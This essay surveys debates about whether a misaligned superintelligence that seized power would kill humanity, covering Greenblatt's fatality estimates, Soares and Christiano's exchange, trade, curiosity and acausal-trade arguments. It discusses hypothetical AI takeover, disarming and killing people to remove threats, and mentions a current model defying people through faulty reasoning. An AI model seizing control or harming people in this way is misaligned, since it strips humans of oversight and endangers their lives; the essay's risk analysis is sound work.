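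Yudkowsky is right that a sacrifice being small is not a reason to make it. But his Arnault analogy is about making a gift, whereas sunlight already reaches Earth and the machine would be taking it away. Arnault's refusal to give strangers $77 doesn't mean he would rob them of it. A strict maximiser would treat giving something away and declining to take it as equivalent, because both leave it with the same amount less than it could have had. An agent with some respect for what others already have would see a large difference. A commenter on a related post by Nate Soares thinks an AI trained on human culture might well acquire such respect. On this view, the AI would have no wish to create humans, but it would avoid harming those who already existed.

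### Could people pay their way?

People can bargain with a superintelligence while they can still resist it, but after a takeover they would have only their work to offer. Optimists often appeal to *comparative advantage*, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries.

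| Country | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both get what they want, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

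The principle compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if taking Sylvania's land would save it two, a ruthless Freedonia would do better to take the land. The calculation also assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive however little they earn.

A machine would face a similar choice over farmland. The world has roughly 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. That much land at a sunny site would supply about 75 kilowatts if it were covered with the thin solar film that Binder designed. The machine would profit from leaving the land to a farmer only if the people the land fed did more for the machine than 75 kilowatts of computers and robots could. Even if the machine's computers were no more efficient than human brains, which use 20 watts each, the same power could run more than 3,000 minds.

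No economic law guarantees that a worker's wage will cover the cost of staying alive. Horses faced this problem when cars arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people still keep some horses, mostly for pleasure, but far fewer than before. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, adds that humans would probably use valuable inputs less efficiently than AI would, and that dealing with humans would have its own costs.

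Other writers are more hopeful about trade. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that someone who could steal may still have reason to negotiate, because trade creates new value. Ants, for example, could clean pipes and crevices that people can't reach. Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that people differ enough from AIs to specialise and trade with them, and so are unlikely to be replaced as horses were.

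Tabarrok's case relies partly on humans owning the AIs and spending the profits on things other humans make, but a takeover would end both. The point about ants is better, since a machine might find some human skills useful. But *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that a superintelligence could probably force people to do whatever they did best. It could also use the same matter and energy to build a better worker. Trade might protect people while the machines lacked robots, but probably not for long after that.

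### Is indifference enough to kill?

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a machine with no feelings about people would still kill them. It could burn living things for energy, and if it didn't, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would freeze them by blocking the sunlight. People would also be a risk to it, because having built one superintelligence, they might build another that could rival it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this.

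Paul Christiano replied beneath the post that Soares should have put numbers on the benefit. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A very slight preference for or against people would therefore outweigh the gain in resources.

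The risk from a rival superintelligence does little to change this. Another commenter pointed out that a machine society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that running them would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

Christiano concluded that a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He ranked complete indifference below three other causes of death: conflict between AIs, weak AIs that kill people to win, and goals that happen to be incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a data centre.

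Soares answered that the post was only about a machine that doesn't care at all, and Christiano largely accepts that such a machine would be deadly. They disagree about how likely a machine is to care a little about people, and whether that would help.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, worked through the numbers in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He starts from a successful takeover by misaligned AIs and considers three ways in which people might die:

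- The AIs kill people in order to win or to keep power, or failed attempts at takeover kill them.
- Industrial expansion destroys the conditions people need, and the AIs don't care enough to prevent it.
- The AIs have goals that involve killing people or changing them so much that it amounts to killing them.

Slight concern for people matters most in the case of *expansion*. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AIs could build at full speed until they were able to make shelters, pause to move people in, and then resume building.

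A delay would lose the AIs only a small share of the resources they could reach. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. He thinks that preserving Earth itself would take more resources than shelters but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as *uploading*, might take only a trillionth.

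He then estimates the chance that slight concern would save people. He gives 85% to the AIs having at least a little motivation to keep people alive, and 20% to some obstacle making a little insufficient:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%

The AIs might also care about people much more than a little, which Greenblatt considers about 30% likely, or might not want to expand quickly. Allowing for both, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

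| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Raise the average toll to about 30% of people |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | Raise the average toll to about 25% of people |
| Goals that involve killing or drastically changing people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore:

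0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

So about half of all people would die on average, though not necessarily half in any particular case. Greenblatt defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection.

These estimates are very uncertain. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then about a third, and later 20%. A reader of the 2025 notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at only 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. If 12% replaced 85% and nothing else changed, slight concern would save people in only about one case in ten. The result depends almost entirely on the chance that the AIs would care even a little, and there is no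 good way to measure that yet.

### When a month is expensive

Leaving people alive would reduce what a patient AI with no rivals could achieve by a billionth. An impatient AI that valued each year at 90% of the one before would lose almost 1% of everything it hoped to achieve if sparing people delayed it by a month. That is nearly nine million times as much, and slight concern for people would not be enough to make the AI accept it. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes takeover less likely.

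Competition could make protecting people a greater sacrifice for an AI. Suppose two equally strong AIs are racing to expand, their industry doubles every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. It ends up half the size of its rival, with a third of the total instead of half. This is a large loss for the AI that paused, even though society as a whole loses almost nothing. If industry doubled every year instead, the pause would leave that AI about 6% smaller than its rival, which is still far too much for an agent willing to give up only a billionth of its resources.

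The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing that both will pause, if each could check that the other had stopped. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last, because he expects a single AI to get far ahead quickly. If he is right, one of the main dangers to survivors is smaller.

The remaining obstacle Greenblatt sees is that AIs might care slightly about people's survival but neglect it. People and organisations seldom act on things they care about only a tiny bit, even when doing so would take few resources, because attending to them takes effort. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better at this, and that they would be unlikely to realise they slightly wanted people to live and still fail to act.

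### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, who otherwise thinks highly of Greenblatt's work, expects far fewer outcomes in which some people die but not everyone. Levin argues that people would resist as industry destroyed their surroundings, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would wipe them out to remove the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to limit the damage until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

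Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these figures Levin derives an expected death toll of about 89% if a takeover happens. The calculation seems to be:

(29 + half of 8) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

This treats all of the 63% as cases without a takeover. A takeover that killed almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers quite possible, would not be counted as a takeover, so the 89% partly results from how Levin divides up the cases.

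The argument about resistance is more persuasive. Slow, accidental death from industry is less likely because people would notice the heat and fight. But this applies mainly while people can still fight, and an AI that had disarmed everyone first could let survivors live at little risk to itself. Greenblatt compares takeovers to human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless because violence provokes resistance. His critics answer that coup leaders need people to rule, and a machine with enough robots would not.

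Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would weigh the tradeoffs so calmly. When current models defy people, faulty reasoning often plays a part, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that real systems were simulated. An AI that made similar mistakes could kill people even if it had some wish to spare them and doing so took few resources.

### Would slight concern be the right kind?

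Humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species with power over weaker ones. They have driven many of those species to extinction, but they also spend money on nature reserves and animal welfare. Christiano infers that some concern for weaker beings is not especially rare or hard to produce, and that it would be strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less of it than people. AIs also learn from human writing, and developers train them to behave kindly.

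In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most ways of caring a little would not help humans. People who love nature would still remove malaria mosquitoes and flesh-eating parasites from it if they could. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise alter them to suit its other preferences.

Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could cause great harm. It might grant every wish, including the first one anyone made for everybody to die. It might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s forever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

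Christiano finds this picture of kindness unnatural. Someone trying to help who learns that the other party hates the proposed help will usually try something else, and an AI that understood people well enough to rule them could ask them what they want. In that exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people and alter them rather than kill them, but he still doubted that it would treat them as they would wish.

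Another objection is that even a billionth of everything within reach could be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still not give up a galaxy for them. Similarly, someone who likes peaches much more than apples spends their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up the billionth, not just a weak preference. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. That describes humans well, but it would not describe an AI that cared only about how much of something the universe ended up containing, because such an AI would have no reason to favour the beings who were there first. The case for survival therefore depends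 on AIs having something like a scruple about harming others, not just a faint liking for humans.

### Curiosity and history

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he argued that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be safe, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids put together are probably less interesting than humanity.

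Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It could learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. It would also eventually learn enough about humans and move on to studying something else.

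An AI may not need curiosity. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that a machine can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and use that to decide whether to gather it, without any urge to explore. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that even a machine that valued interesting things could probably make something more interesting than people out of the same matter. If it valued history, a digital record of humanity might satisfy it.

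The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years* reports that in a July 2026 interview Musk thought humans were unlikely to be in charge of AI in ten years, and compared humans and AI to chimpanzees and humans. He still considered abundance for everyone the most likely outcome. The comparison gives little support to that hope, because chimpanzees are endangered even though people find them fascinating.

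*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, instead argues that preserving the living world is in the AI's own interest, because the AI will know much more later and bringing that world back might take more resources than preserving it. This is a sensible reason for an AI to delay anything irreversible if it thinks it may one day want people. But it could store most of what it might need as genetic samples and brain scans, without keeping anyone alive.

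### Buyers in distant galaxies

A superintelligence might keep humans alive because, as it spread, it could meet aliens who cared about the species it had displaced and would offer it something for having spared them. Some researchers also take seriously *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. In a related example from Christiano, a civilisation that survived its own AI could run simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat their creators well. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a test would have a small reason to treat humans well.

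Greenblatt relies somewhat more on these kinds of trade than on kindness. He thinks that most civilisations might have better uses for their resources, but that a tiny fraction of them caring would be enough.

An alien buyer would have to want these particular humans alive, not just more happy beings somewhere, and might accept a recording instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most plausible way for anyone to live on after a takeover is that aliens buy a copy of Earth's records and run digital humans for their own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. Nobody knows whether aliens exist within reach or what they would pay for, so this hope deserves much less weight than the possibility that the AI itself has some scruples.

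### Survival without power

Survivors could not enforce the terms they lived under. An AI that cared slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, and they could neither leave the shelters nor replace the AI. Even in a pleasant enclosure, humanity would lose nearly everything it might have done with the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Greenblatt thinks extinction is much less likely than they do, but agrees that the future would probably be far worse than one that people controlled.

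This is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares don't qualify the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed, and that possibility is no reason to drink the poison.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that someone who expects people to survive in a small corner of the universe should not tell them they will almost certainly die, just as climate campaigners should not claim that missing an emissions target will kill everyone. Soares replied that he does expect people to die in the ordinary sense, and that he thinks it unlikely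 that humanity will live on in permanent confinement.

The commenter is right to insist on the difference between the two outcomes, because a parent has good reason to care which one happens. The difference matters less when deciding whether to risk a takeover. Christiano considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and Greenblatt doubts that the difference between 10% and 90% should change what anyone does.
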